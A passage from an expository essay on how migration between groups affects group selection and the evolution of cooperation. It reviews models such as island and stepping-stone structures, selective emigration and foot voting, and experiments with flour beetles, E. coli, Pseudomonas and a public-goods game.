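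Altruists can break even because most of them lose for only one round, while the few in successful groups gain for many. With B = 3, C = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the average altruist loses 0.78 in the first round at the critical F_ST of 0.07. Only about one altruist in 185 lives in a group where at least a third of the members are altruists, and the rest stop cooperating after that round. Those who continue gain 0.14 in each of the other 999 rounds, for a total of 144. Averaged over all 185, that is 0.78, which just offsets the first-round loss.

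So the result depends on the rare groups in which altruists are concentrated. Schonmann and colleagues show that the share of altruists across groups follows a distribution with a much fatter tail than a bell curve with a small spread, under which there would be practically no such groups. This corrects an earlier analysis, which had concluded that rare cooperators could not spread in large groups. The difference can't be detected from F_ST alone, because it measures the variance of the distribution and not its shape.

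This is not weak altruism, since any single altruist would do better by becoming a non-altruist. (In the two-player version of the game, by contrast, someone who returns cooperation for cooperation can profit from it personally once the habit is common.)

How far this weakens the 4Nm threshold depends on how quickly altruists give up. The table assumes that they stop after one failure. If they take longer, Schonmann and colleagues suggest dividing the number of rounds by the number of failures needed to make them stop. Someone who hunts with the group 1,000 times but needs ten bad experiences to stop belongs in the row for 100 rounds. Altruists who can spread when rare may still not take over. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2018), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, distinguish two critical migration rates. Altruists can replace everyone else below the lower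 rate and disappear above the higher one, which is the rate given in the table. Between the two rates, both types typically end up coexisting.

Fog writes that all quantitative models count against group selection in human evolution. This model is an exception, at least for activities that a group repeats many times and that individuals can abandon when they don't benefit. But it assumes that a successful group can replace any other group in the population, however far away.

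### Migration and competition between neighbours

In reality migrants usually go to a nearby group. The "stepping-stone" model places the groups on a grid and lets them exchange members only with those around them. James Crow and Kenichi Aoki calculated F_ST for such grids numerically in 1984 and found that it rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. Cox and Durrett (2002), in *The Stepping Stone Model*, proved this mathematically. For a square grid with L groups on a side, where migrants move to one of the four nearest groups, their formula becomes

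F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 2πNm/ln L)

With one migrant per generation, F_ST is about 0.27 for 100 groups on a grid and 0.38 for 2,500, compared with 0.20 in the island model. The required b/c falls from 4 in the island model to 2.7 for 100 groups and 1.6 for 2,500. Geneticists had commonly assumed that a grid behaves like one well-mixed population once groups exchange about four migrants per generation. Cox and Durrett show that this takes many more migrants than ln L, so the number needed grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

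The extra variance from migration between neighbours lies between groups that are far apart. If we compare a group with its immediate neighbour instead of the whole population, the same theory gives 1/(1 + 4Nm) again, however large the grid. Migration between neighbours therefore seems to favour costly practices less if a group also competes mainly with its neighbours, because its cooperation then helps it only to the extent that it is more cooperative than they are.

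Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, calculated how much local competition weakens group selection. Their model arranges groups of n individuals in a ring. From time to time, an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a group-mate, two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places, or a whole group copies itself. Defectors are more likely to reproduce as individuals, while groups with more cooperators are more likely to be copied. In the local version of the model, the copy replaces one of the parent group's neighbours. In the global version, it replaces a group chosen at random from the whole ring, and the groups in between shift one place.

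For a large number of groups and weak selection, cooperation has the advantage if

global competition: b/c > K(1 − r_s) / [1 + (n − 1)r_s]

local competition: b/c > K(1 − r_s) / [1 + (n − 1)r_s − n r_1]

Here r_s is the relatedness of two members of the same group and r_1 that of two individuals from neighbouring groups. K depends on group size and on how often individuals reproduce compared with groups. The additional term n r_1 represents the benefit lost when cooperative groups replace other cooperative groups.

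Suppose groups have ten members, r_s is 0.3 and r_1 is 0.2. The denominator is 3.7 under global competition and 1.7 under local competition, so local competition more than doubles the required b/c. Relatedness within groups is in fact somewhat higher when competition is local, which makes up for part of the difference. But Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is still always higher if there are more than three groups.

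The gap between the two thresholds is widest at intermediate migration rates. If migration is close to zero, nearly every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. When a group then replaces another of the same kind, nothing changes under either rule, and the thresholds coincide. They also coincide if migration is so high that neighbouring groups are no more alike than any other two groups.

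Researchers who put a measured F_ST into the usual condition implicitly assume global competition. If real groups compete at least partly with their neighbours, the calculation makes cooperation look easier than it is. Correcting it would require data on how far competition reaches, which Akdeniz and van Veelen expect to be hard to get. The objection applies to the rise in F_ST on Crow and Aoki's grids and to the results of Schonmann and colleagues.

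In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (June 2026), Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli found that cooperation survived only if selection between groups acted locally, which might seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their model has 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals, arranged in a ring. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma inside their group, and each group plays another with its two neighbours, cooperating as much as its average member does. A cooperative group therefore pays a cost to help its neighbours. This makes cooperation a disadvantage at both levels, whereas in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model it always helps the group. No individual migrates. Instead, a group splits in two, and one half takes over a neighbour's place.

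The outcome depended on which neighbour disappeared:

| Group that splits | Group that it replaces | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier if its payoff is high | Random neighbour | Disappears |
| Likelier if its payoff is high | Neighbour with the lower payoff | Can persist |
| Random | Neighbour with the lower payoff | Can persist |

The rule in the first row is close to Akdeniz and van Veelen's local version and fails for the same reason. The best-performing groups sit among other cooperative groups, so their offspring mostly replace cooperators. Cooperation disappeared under this rule even when Ispolatov and colleagues switched off selection inside the groups. When the neighbour with the lower payoff disappears instead, cooperative groups can spread by replacing less cooperative ones. Cooperation also persisted when a randomly chosen group disappeared from the ring and the better of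 its two neighbours filled the gap. The two papers therefore use "local" differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen limit where a group's offspring can go, while Ispolatov and colleagues also let the neighbours' payoffs decide which of them survives.

Splitting, like drift, also creates variance between groups. If a group of 100 with 50% cooperators splits in two and a coin toss assigns each member to a half, the share of cooperators in each half will typically be about five percentage points away from 50%. Ispolatov and colleagues varied the randomness of this sorting, up to five times the coin-toss level. More randomness raised V_B, and with it cooperation, as long as the neighbour with the lower payoff disappeared. When a random neighbour disappeared, even large differences between the halves did not preserve cooperation.

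## Models in which migration helps group selection

In Wright's island model, every group sends out the same number of migrants, so migration only makes groups more alike. But a successful group may also spread its habits through the members who leave. If cooperation lets a group raise more young than it has room for, the surplus can settle elsewhere and spread cooperation there. Complete isolation would prevent this process, which biologists call selective emigration.

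### Groups that export their surplus

Rogers gives every group the same fixed number of members, n, so a group can outdo the others only by sending out more emigrants. A group consisting only of altruists produces 1 + g times as many emigrants per head as a group without any. All emigrants have the same chance of finding a place, and newcomers fill a fraction m of every group. The success of group i therefore has two parts. The first, 1 − m, comes from offspring who stay at home and is the same for every group. The second is the group's share of the places open to migrants:

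w_i = (1 − m) + m(1 + g p_i)/(1 + g p)

This has the familiar form 1 + b(p_i − p), with

b = mg/(1 + gp)

As long as g is small or altruists are rare, b is roughly m times g. Doubling the migration rate doubles the benefit, because a surplus counts only if it finds somewhere to live. In the island model a costly practice needs b/c above 4nm. Putting mg in place of b makes m cancel, which leaves g/c > 4n. The more exact version for many groups is

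g/c > 2n(2 − m)

So more migration makes it slightly easier for altruism to spread. With ten members per group and a cost c of 1%, an altruistic group has to send out 36% more emigrants than a selfish one if m is 0.2, 30% more if m is 0.5, and 20% more if everybody leaves home every generation.

The conditions for altruism are still strict. The required ratio of g to the cost stays between two and four times the group size at any migration rate, so in groups of 100, g must be at least 200 times the cost. Altruism between full siblings requires a benefit of only twice the cost. Rogers adds that siblings must first recognise one another, while an altruist in this model can help group-mates indiscriminately. If recognising relatives made altruism a hundred times as costly, kin selection and group selection would be about equally strong in groups of 100.

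The benefit also shrinks as altruists become common, because their emigrants then compete for places with emigrants from other altruistic groups. Selection can therefore leave a mixture of altruists and non-altruists. With n = 10, m = 0.5 and c = 0.01, altruists increase from rarity if g is above 0.30, but they replace everyone else only if g is above 0.43. If g is 0.35, they level off at about 48%.

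Rogers also varied where the emigrants settle. He measured how much each pattern helps by dividing 2n by the required g/c. The result is 1 when the whole population mixes completely, and a value of 2 would mean the required g/c is half as large. The last column gives the number of generations needed to get halfway to these values from any starting point.

| Where migrants go | Number of groups | Measure if m = 0.2 | Measure if m = 0.8 | Generations to get halfway (m = 0.2) |
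|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any group | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Four neighbours on a grid | 100 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 17 |
| Four neighbours on a grid | 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1,664 |
| Two neighbours on a ring | 100 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 878 |
| Two neighbours on a ring | 10,000 | 833 | 834 | 8.8 million |

Rings are less promising than they look, as the last column shows. The calculation also leaves out the effect of selection on F_ST. When Rogers simulated a ring of 100 groups with strong selection and an m of 0.2, the measure was only 0.5, and it stayed below 2 in every run with selection. Genetic data from several human populations gave values between 0.7 and 2.3, except for a string of settlements around the Arctic Ocean, which really is a ring and gave 71. Only group size makes a large difference. Migration by relatives together also helps, but Rogers estimates that it would at most roughly triple the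 measure.

### The third phase of Wright's theory

Selective emigration was originally part of Sewall Wright's "shifting balance" theory. Some genes are useful only in combination, so a population may have to pass through a worse state to reach a better one, and ordinary selection won't take it there. Wright proposed three phases. First, genetic drift carries one small group through the worse state by chance. Next, selection within that group completes the new combination. Finally, the improved group sends out more migrants than the others and so spreads its genes through the species.

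The first phase requires isolated groups, and the third requires migration between them. Wright knew this, according to Rogers, and wrote in 1932 that some crossbreeding between groups is favourable, "but not too much". The requirements don't conflict if the phases happen at different times, with generations of drift followed by a change in conditions that starts the export. If the phases happen at the same time, the migration rate has to suit both. Wright apparently expected an intermediate rate to work best, but never published a detailed analysis. In Rogers's model, the highest rates work best, but only by a small margin.

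That doesn't quite refute Wright, because the model assumes that each gene acts independently. Rogers thinks the model therefore underestimates selective emigration, which, unlike selection on individuals, can act on whole combinations of genes. But migrants who mate with locals pass on only half of their genes, which may break up a combination.

Wright's third phase also differs from the spread of altruism in that a gene combination may be at a disadvantage while it is rare but at an advantage once it is common. Migrants then only have to make it common enough for selection within the group to favour it, rather than sustain it against selection indefinitely.

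### An optimal migration rate

*Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Schweitzer and Behera, 2012) models islands on which everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma four times with everyone else on the same island. Some players always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first game and then copy the other player's last move. After each generation, strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. On an isolated island, tit-for-tat takes over if more than 20% of the players start with it, and disappears if fewer do.

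In the main test, five of six islands start with only defectors. After each generation, the same fraction of each island's players leaves and spreads evenly over the other islands. If the sixth island starts with 40% tit-for-tat players, cooperation takes over everywhere at migration rates between 7% and 9.5%. If it starts with 100%, the upper limit rises to 15.5%. Below the range, the defecting islands stay as they are, and above it, cooperation disappears from all six.

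The lower limit exists because migration must replace the tit-for-tat players that selection removes from the defecting islands. While these players are below the 20% mark on an island, selection removes at most about one percentage point of them per generation. At a migration rate of 7%, each defecting island gets 1.4% of its members from the cooperative island, and about four-fifths of those are cooperators, which is just about enough to offset the loss. The upper limit exists because the cooperative island receives a defector for nearly every cooperator it sends out, so if it sends out too many, its own share of cooperators falls below 20%. The export can also fail because the cooperators are spread too thinly, as happens with eight islands.

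Islands in this model neither grow nor send out more migrants when they do well, so b is zero and the result isn't group selection in the sense of Price's equation. Migration only lets a practice that already benefits its followers where it is common spread to places where it is rare. It wouldn't help a practice that always puts its followers at a disadvantage.

### People who move to better-off groups

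Migrants need not be a random sample, and people often choose where to go. Sjödin traces one version of this idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who suggested in 1956 that "foot voting" could solve the free-rider problem in local government. Boyd and Richerson modelled a similar idea for cultural evolution in *Voting with your feet* (2009). People tend to leave poorer, more violent or less just societies for better ones. If the newcomers adopt the local norms, norms that make a society attractive gain followers.

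The result depends mostly on the assumption about newcomers. If people keep their habits when they move, migration doesn't change the overall share of each habit, which only births, deaths and changes of habit can alter. In Rogers's model the change comes from births, because altruistic groups raise more emigrants, while here it comes from migrants who give up one norm for another.

Suppose, for example, that two societies have different norms, and everyone follows the norm of their own society. Each year 2% of the people in the worse-off society move to the better-off one, and 1% of the people in the better-off society move the other way. All the migrants adopt the norm of the society they join. The better norm's share of the whole population then settles at two-thirds, where the two flows are equal. F_ST remains at 1 however many people move. V_W is zero, so it doesn't matter how much the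 norm would disadvantage its followers in a mixed society.

Boyd and Richerson likewise find that the attractive norm becomes more common than its rival but never eliminates it, as long as pressures within each society are strong enough to keep the societies different. If migration is stronger than those pressures, the outcome also depends on the societies' initial sizes, so a better norm may lose because it started in a small society.

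*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi 2018) examines what happens when newcomers keep their habits. In the model, one group of cooperators is surrounded by a very large population of defectors, who move in faster the better off the group is. Cooperators punish defectors, so cooperators do better than defectors as long as they make up more than half of the group. But if nobody ever changes habits, the newcomers gradually replace the cooperators until none are left, and the inflow slows only as the group gets poorer.

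Mesoudi then adds acculturation in the form of conformity. Everyone in the group looks at five others and is more likely than a random copier to adopt the majority's habit, with a parameter a setting the strength of this bias. If four of the five cooperate, a random copier has an 80% chance of cooperating, and someone with an a of 0.4 has an 88% chance. At a maximum migration rate of 10% per time step, an a of about 0.4 preserves cooperation at a high level, while 0.3 is too weak. Weak conformity can be worse for cooperation than none, because conformity favours defection once defectors are in the majority. With an a of 0.1, cooperation disappears within about 100 time steps, compared with several thousand without conformity. Copying whoever does best has much the same effect as conformity in this model, but only if the punishment is severe enough.

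This tests whether a cooperative group can survive when it attracts many migrants. It doesn't show that the group's norm would spread, because the outside population is always all defectors and the group can't grow.

Whom newcomers copy matters as much as how readily they copy. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of research on acculturation, models conformity with a formula in which a person who sees a habit in a share x of other people adopts it with probability x^f/[x^f + (1 − x)^f], where any f above 1 means conformity. If f = 2 and 80% of a society follows a norm, a newcomer who looks at the whole society has a 94% probability of adopting it, but one who looks only at a neighbourhood where 30% follow it has a 16% probability. Conformity thus preserves old habits when migrants live mainly among one another. In Mesoudi's simulations of neutral habits, too, acculturation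 maintains fewer differences between groups when people learn mostly from those who already resemble them.

The anthropologist John Hawks raises a more basic doubt in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, a response to a 2008 essay in which Richerson and Boyd argued that immigration now causes far more cultural evolution than conquest does. He objects that institutions consist of many ideas that work only together, and that a fairly small amount of graft and violence can subvert a legal system that relies on widespread honesty, as in Chicago in the 1920s. This is a serious objection to the model, since it means that a good institution may fail well before its followers are in the minority. Hawks also points out that Japan adopted many foreign ideas between 1860 and 1930 without mass immigration, but this shows only that ideas can also spread in other ways.

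### Cooperators who leave defectors

Migration can help group selection even when individuals never change their behavior, if it brings cooperators together. *On the Evolutionary Edge of Migration as an Assortative Mating Device* (Stark, Behrens and Wang, 2008) adds such migration to a haystack model with two founders per stack. The founders first pair up at random. Before they breed, a fraction q of the cooperators paired with defectors leave and pair with each other. The defectors they leave behind then pair with each other too.

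Suppose that two cooperators leave 5 descendants each and two defectors 3 each, while in a mixed pair the defector leaves 6 and the cooperator 1. A rare cooperator almost always starts with a defector, so it can expect 5q + 1(1 − q) descendants, against 3 for a typical defector. It does better if q is above 1/2. A rare defector among cooperators can expect 3q + 6(1 − q), against 5 for a typical cooperator, and does worse if q is above 1/3. This gives three ranges:

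| Share of mismatched cooperators who find each other (q) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Defectors take over |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Depends on the start; if q is 0.4, cooperators need more than two-thirds |
| Above 1/2 | Cooperators take over |

Moving may also be costly. If each cooperator who re-pairs loses half a descendant, the upper limit rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

Stark and colleagues present this as the opposite of what Wilson and Bergstrom had concluded about migration between haystacks. The two conclusions are compatible because random migration mixes the groups, whereas this kind sorts them. F_ST rises from 1/2, its value without re-pairing, to (1 + q)/2. The sorting requires cooperators to recognise one another without error, so a defector who could pass for a cooperator would disrupt it. A cooperator must also be able to push out the defector who lives with its new partner.

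Migration can help cooperators even if they don't know where to go. In Kroumi (2025), *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, the offspring of cooperators are more likely to leave home if there are many defectors there, but they settle in a random group and replace a random member of it. Their extra chance of leaving is proportional to (1 − y)^γ, where y is the share of cooperators at home. A low γ makes them sensitive to even a few defectors. In a group with 80% cooperators, the extra chance is 45% of its maximum if γ is 0.5, but below 1% if γ is 3. When few others migrate, the extra movement helps cooperation if γ is below 2 and harms it if γ is above 2. When migration is already high, the extra movement makes no difference.

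Kroumi attributes this to sensitive cooperators escaping early and forming clusters. But the calculation takes group composition from a model in which everyone migrates at the same rate, so extra clustering can't affect the result. The equations suggest another reason. An offspring that stays in a mostly cooperative group will probably replace a cooperator, while one that leaves replaces a random member of the population. Leaving therefore helps cooperation if there are more cooperators at home than elsewhere, and harms it if there are fewer. Sensitive cooperators often leave mostly cooperative groups, whereas tolerant ones leave only groups with few cooperators, where they would have replaced defectors.

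Ecologists describe a similar reversal outside the study of cooperation. Dispersal usually lowers fitness because it takes individuals away from places where their parents did well. But Bolnick and Otto (2013), in *The magnitude of local adaptation under genotype-dependent dispersal*, note that dispersal can lower fitness less, or even raise it, if individuals move towards places that suit them.

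### Who moves, where they go and which habits they keep

Models in which migration helps group selection differ from those in which it does harm in who moves, where the migrants go, and whether they keep their old habits. The earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators shows how much these differences matter. Suppose each group has 100 members, and 20 members of each group move to the other. A "cross-section" of migrants contains the same share of cooperators as the group it leaves.

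| Who moves, and where | Habits | First group | Second group | Overall | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Cross-section of the second group, to the first | Kept | 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Cross-section of the second group, to the first | Local mix adopted | 80% | 20% | 56% | 0.35 |
| Cross-section of the first group, to the second | Local mix adopted | 80% | 20% | 44% | 0.35 |
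| All cooperators in the second group, to the first | Kept | 83% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |

Twenty people move in every row but the first. Yet cooperation may become more common, less common or neither, and the groups may become more alike or less. A migration rate alone therefore can't tell us whether migration favours a costly practice. The models answer the three questions as follows:

| Model | Who moves | Where they go | Old habits |
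|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's island model | Equally many from every group | Any group | Kept |
| Rogers | More from altruistic groups | Any group, or a nearby one | Kept |
| Schweitzer and Behera | Equally many from every island | All other islands | Kept at first, then dropped if others earn more |
| Boyd and Richerson | More from worse-off societies | Better-off societies | Dropped |
| Mesoudi | Defectors | The cooperative group | Kept, or dropped in part |
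| Stark and colleagues | Cooperators paired with defectors | Other cooperators | Kept |
| Kroumi | More of the cooperators who live among defectors | Any group | Kept |

Migration weakens group selection most when people move to successful groups and keep their old habits, because defectors then join groups of cooperators. If migrants instead adopt the habits of the group they join, movement towards successful groups is the most favourable case for the spread of a norm that disadvantages the individuals who follow it.

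For a real group, all three answers have to come from observation. Balinese rice farmers, for example, coordinate their planting and irrigation through associations called subaks. The rules of the more productive subaks could have spread through farmers moving there and adopting them. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* calls this plausible but finds little evidence of such moves, partly because property rights may have made it hard for farmers to get new land. We also can't tell from the rules themselves how they spread, because people can copy a successful group without joining it, as *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* points out.

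## Experiments with beetles, microbes and people

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who moves, where they go and how often, while keeping other conditions the same. If the outcomes then differ, the pattern of movement is the cause. Field observations can rarely establish this. But because researchers choose the migration rates, we can't learn from these experiments how much movement happens in nature.

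### Beetles and flies that move for a reason

In *Phase III of Wright's Shifting Balance Process*, Wade (2013) compared two ways of moving flour beetles between groups. Some populations followed the island model, in which migration doesn't depend on a group's fitness. In the others, high-fitness groups sent migrants to low-fitness groups, as in the third phase of Wright's theory. The average migration rate was the same, but F_ST for a neutral marker (a gene that doesn't affect fitness) was higher in the second set of populations.

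This happens because migration is more uneven when fit groups export migrants. As in the earlier example of unequal migration, the groups that receive few migrants raise the average F_ST by more than the others lower it.

This result applies to genes that don't contribute to a group's fitness. Genes that do contribute spread from fit groups to unfit ones, which should make the groups more alike in the traits that group selection favours.

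Export also achieves little unless the groups that receive the migrants come to resemble those that sent them. Wade and Griesemer (1998), in *Populational Heritability*, measured this resemblance in beetles by comparing the average fitness of each new group with that of its parent groups, weighted by their contributions. A value of 1 means that a difference between parent groups reappears in full among their offspring groups, and 0 means that it disappears. The estimates were between 0.64 and 0.69 one generation after migration and between 0.52 and 0.55 after two, so more than half of a group's advantage remained. Wade and Griesemer also warn that some natural migration happens regardless of fitness and brings members of unfit groups into fit ones.

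Migration can even make groups more different if the migrants differ from those who stay. Kempton describes a 1970 experiment by Thoday and Gibson with two populations of fruit flies, in which whether a fly moved depended only on the number of bristles on its body. The populations diverged rapidly, and the difference was mainly genetic. Variation within each population fell, as did the proportion of flies they exchanged. This is the same kind of sorting as in Stark and colleagues' model, where cooperators leave defectors, except that the experimenters identified which flies should move.

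### Bacteria that migrate next door or anywhere

Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, kept the migration rate constant and changed only how far the migrants moved. They grew three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in plates with many small wells, each holding one group. One strain produces toxins, another is sensitive to them and the third is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer.

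In this community, slow growth puts resistant cells at a disadvantage, because a faster-growing mutant displaces its slower relatives wherever they live together. But patches of slow growers last longer, because a patch of fast growers soon overruns the producers next to it and then has nothing to protect it from the sensitive strain.

Every 12 hours, Nahum and colleagues transferred a fortieth of each well's contents to fresh growth medium. Each new well also had a one-in-three chance of receiving the same volume from another old well. If all wells are equally dense, about a quarter of the bacteria starting each round are immigrants. In some populations the immigrants came from one of the four adjoining wells, and in others from any well on the plates. There were five populations of each kind, each with 192 wells and 36 transfers. Five more populations, with 96 wells each, contained only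 the resistant strain and had migration only between adjoining wells.

At the end of the experiment, Nahum and colleagues made resistant bacteria from every population compete with their common ancestor. Those that had lived with both other strains and local migration were the weakest competitors, which suggests that they had remained slow growers. The resistant bacteria did significantly better where migration was unrestricted and where they had lived alone. So local migration by itself was not enough to keep growth slow. Without the other two strains, fast-growing patches suffered no penalty, so selection could not act on differences between groups.

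Local migration also slows the spread of any advantageous mutant, which might explain the result without group selection. Nahum and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 10,000 wells. They gave a population of resistant bacteria the same patches and migrations as in the full community, but made a patch's survival independent of how fast its members grew. After 100 transfers, the slower spread of mutants accounted for part of the difference in competitive ability. After 400, these bacteria were as competitive as those in a full community whose resistant wells the program shuffled at every step, and only the unshuffled community still showed restraint.

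Eshelman and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, found a similar effect in T4, a virus that infects bacteria, which they kept in groups of *E. coli*. Unrestricted migration favoured viruses that enter and leave their hosts quickly, although these viruses produce fewer offspring overall because they wipe out the hosts. When migration was restricted, less infectious and less harmful viruses did better. They traced the faster strategy to mutations in a single gene, which were more common under unrestricted migration.

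Bashey (2007) points out that in two of these experiments, by Kerr and colleagues in 2006 and by Boots and Mealor in 2007, "restrained" parasites infected fewer hosts but did not harm each host less. Dividing a population into groups also does not always favour restraint. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (2017) reports an exception, from 24 virus populations of 12 wells each that evolved for about 20 generations. The fast-killing viruses spread less well to new hosts but won when several viruses infected the same cell. The experimenters added enough virus to make such multiple infections common everywhere.

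Kummerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, found another exception in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which cooperates to scavenge iron. Limited dispersal did not favour cooperation, because it kept relatives together but also made them compete with one another for resources, and the two effects cancelled out. Akdeniz and van Veelen's calculations describe the same problem for whole groups. Cooperation did benefit when bacteria dispersed in groups, because relatives stayed together but competed mostly with non-relatives. Slatkin's comparison of colonists from a single source with colonists from a common pool explains why moving together helps.

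This seems to contradict the results with *E. coli*, but the difference probably comes from what happens to the losers. In Nahum and colleagues' wells, a different strain replaced patches of unrestrained bacteria, so restrained bacteria were not competing only with their relatives.

### Mixing only the dispersers

Groups can stay separate for most of their lives and still lose their differences when their offspring disperse. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (2020). In still liquid, the bacterium forms a mat of sticky cells at the surface, where there is oxygen. Mutations in the mat produce non-sticky cells, which can disperse. Further mutations among their descendants produce sticky cells that form new mats.

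Each generation lasted about nine days. A single sticky cell founded a mat, which grew for six days. Rose and colleagues then transferred its non-sticky cells, the dispersers, to fresh tubes for three days and picked one colony of the most common new sticky type to found the next mat. A mat that collapsed or produced no dispersers left no descendants. Each treatment had 15 populations of eight mats, which evolved for ten generations. In one treatment they kept each mat's dispersers separate, and in the other they pooled the dispersers from all surviving mats and used the mixture to start all eight tubes.

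| Change after ten generations | Dispersers kept apart | Dispersers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Success of mats in leaving offspring mats | Increased | No significant change |
| Number of cells per mat | Decreased | Increased |
| Rate of switching between cell types | Increased greatly | Increased slightly |

A mat can't reproduce without dispersers, so it depends on reliable switching. But the ancestral lines that switched most readily tended to grow least densely (the correlation was −0.7). When dispersers from different mats shared a tube, the line with the most sticky cells after three days founded the next mat, which favored lines that grew densely over lines that switched readily.

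Reliable switching would have been useful even with pooling. According to *Appendix S1 Extended Methods* (2020), Rose and colleagues ran all their fitness tests under the pooled life cycle. The lines that had evolved with separate dispersers therefore left more offspring mats than their ancestors in the same conditions where the other lines had failed to improve.

One cause is probably a loss of variance between groups. Every mat grew from a single cell in both treatments, so F_ST at founding was 1 whenever the mats differed at all. But the variance between groups, V_B, is F_ST times p(1 − p), so it falls to zero if one type takes over the whole population. A mat that happens to produce dispersers early can dominate the pool, and its descendants then found most or all of the next eight mats. Rose and colleagues did not measure this loss but inferred it because mats in the pooled treatment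 looked identical. Pooling also intensified competition between cells, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

When Rose and colleagues ran simulations without the conflict between growth and switching, switching improved under both treatments, though less with pooling. So pooling does the most damage when what helps the group harms the individual.

Other researchers have mixed cooperators and cheats directly. *Microbial Primer* (2024) describes an experiment in which *P. aeruginosa* infected mice. The cooperators coordinated their behaviour with chemical signals, and the cheats did not. The cooperators outcompeted the cheats when the bacteria in each infection were closely related, but lost to them when relatedness was low.

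### Migration as a source of new variants

Migration may also supply the variation on which selection acts. *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* (2007) compared several migration rates in bacteria and the viruses that attack them. Migration enabled the viruses to infect a wider range of the bacteria, but the effect levelled off at a rate of about 1%. Among the populations that had any migration, the rate made no detectable difference to the range infected. This trait helps viruses overcome their hosts' defences, unlike a practice that puts those who follow it at a disadvantage, but the result is still a reason not to assume that doubling migration doubles its effect.

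*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) followed a virus in containers of compost microbes. In closed containers, the virus caused huge outbreaks but showed no detectable evolution over 40 weeks. When the experimenters let microbes move between containers, existing versions of the virus recombined and many new mutations appeared, mostly in the genes for recognising hosts. The new versions then spread from container to container and replaced the old ones. Migration thus gave the virus new abilities and made the communities more alike, so the effect on V_B alone would be a poor guide to whether migration did harm.

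### People who choose their group

Experimenters chose the groups for the beetles and bacteria, but *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment in which people chose their own. Gürerk first published it in 2006 with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. The 84 participants played 30 rounds of a public-goods game. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two groups, received 20 money units and could put any number of them into a common fund. The payoffs imply that the fund grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. In a group of five, a player who contributed one unit would get back only 0.32, but the group as a whole would gain 0.6.

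The only difference in the groups' rules was that one group let players reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Punishing someone cost the punisher one unit for every three that the target lost.

| | Group with sanctions | Group without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, round 1 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average payoff, round 1 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
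| Share of players, round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, round 30 | 19.4 | 0 |

In the first round, eleven players in the group with sanctions contributed at least 15 units and also punished others. The punishment was so heavy that the group earned less than the one without sanctions. But free-riders then stopped free-riding or left, and contributions in the group without sanctions collapsed. From round 5 on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group, and players moved to the group with sanctions.

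Newcomers mostly took on the habits of the group they joined. About 80% of players who moved to the group with sanctions raised their contribution at once, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Self-interest can explain this, because free-riders there could expect punishment. But 63% of players also started punishing as soon as they had moved, which self-interest can't explain, since a player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others earns more. As punishment succeeded, few people were left to punish, so its cost fell. Towards the end, high contributors who punished earned under 2% less than those who didn't.

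This is close to Boyd and Richerson's model, in which people move to better-off societies and adopt their norms. If the newcomers had kept free-riding, the same movement would have filled the successful group with free-riders, as happens in Mesoudi's model when migrants don't acculturate.

Free choice also sorted the players before anyone had influenced anyone else. In the first round, 48% of those who chose sanctions contributed at least 15 units, compared with 11% of the others. If all the players under each rule are counted as one group, F_ST is 0.17. Assigning the same people to the two rules at random would give about 0.01 on average. Nobody in Gürerk's experiment moved at random, so the results can't show whether the punishers would have prevailed if the experimenters had kept reshuffling the groups.

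Freedom to move is not enough to preserve cooperation either. In a second set of experiments, Gürerk tested punishment and reward separately. A group that could only punish did as well as the one with both options. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high but fell to a low level, even though players were just as free to move. Players mostly rewarded people who already cooperated, which did little to change the behaviour of free-riders.

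The experiment made a norm unusually easy to spread. Newcomers could adopt it by choosing a larger number, whereas a working practice in a real organisation may take skills, equipment and the help of colleagues. No number of newcomers could change the rule that allowed punishment. Players could move for free, and after every round they all received anonymous details about everyone in both groups. When Gürerk gave new players similar information, about how earlier players had fared, they were significantly less reluctant to join the group that punished, and that group reached full cooperation sooner.

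## Differences between human groups that exchange members

In Gürerk's experiment, most players who joined the successful group adopted its habits at once. If people outside the laboratory do something similar, it would help explain why human groups keep their own customs and norms even though people have always moved between them. Estimates of the share of people who leave the community they were born in range from 10% to 33%, for places as different as !Kung villages in southern Africa and villages in Oxfordshire. Mesoudi points out that this much movement would soon erase the differences between groups if habits spread the way genes do.

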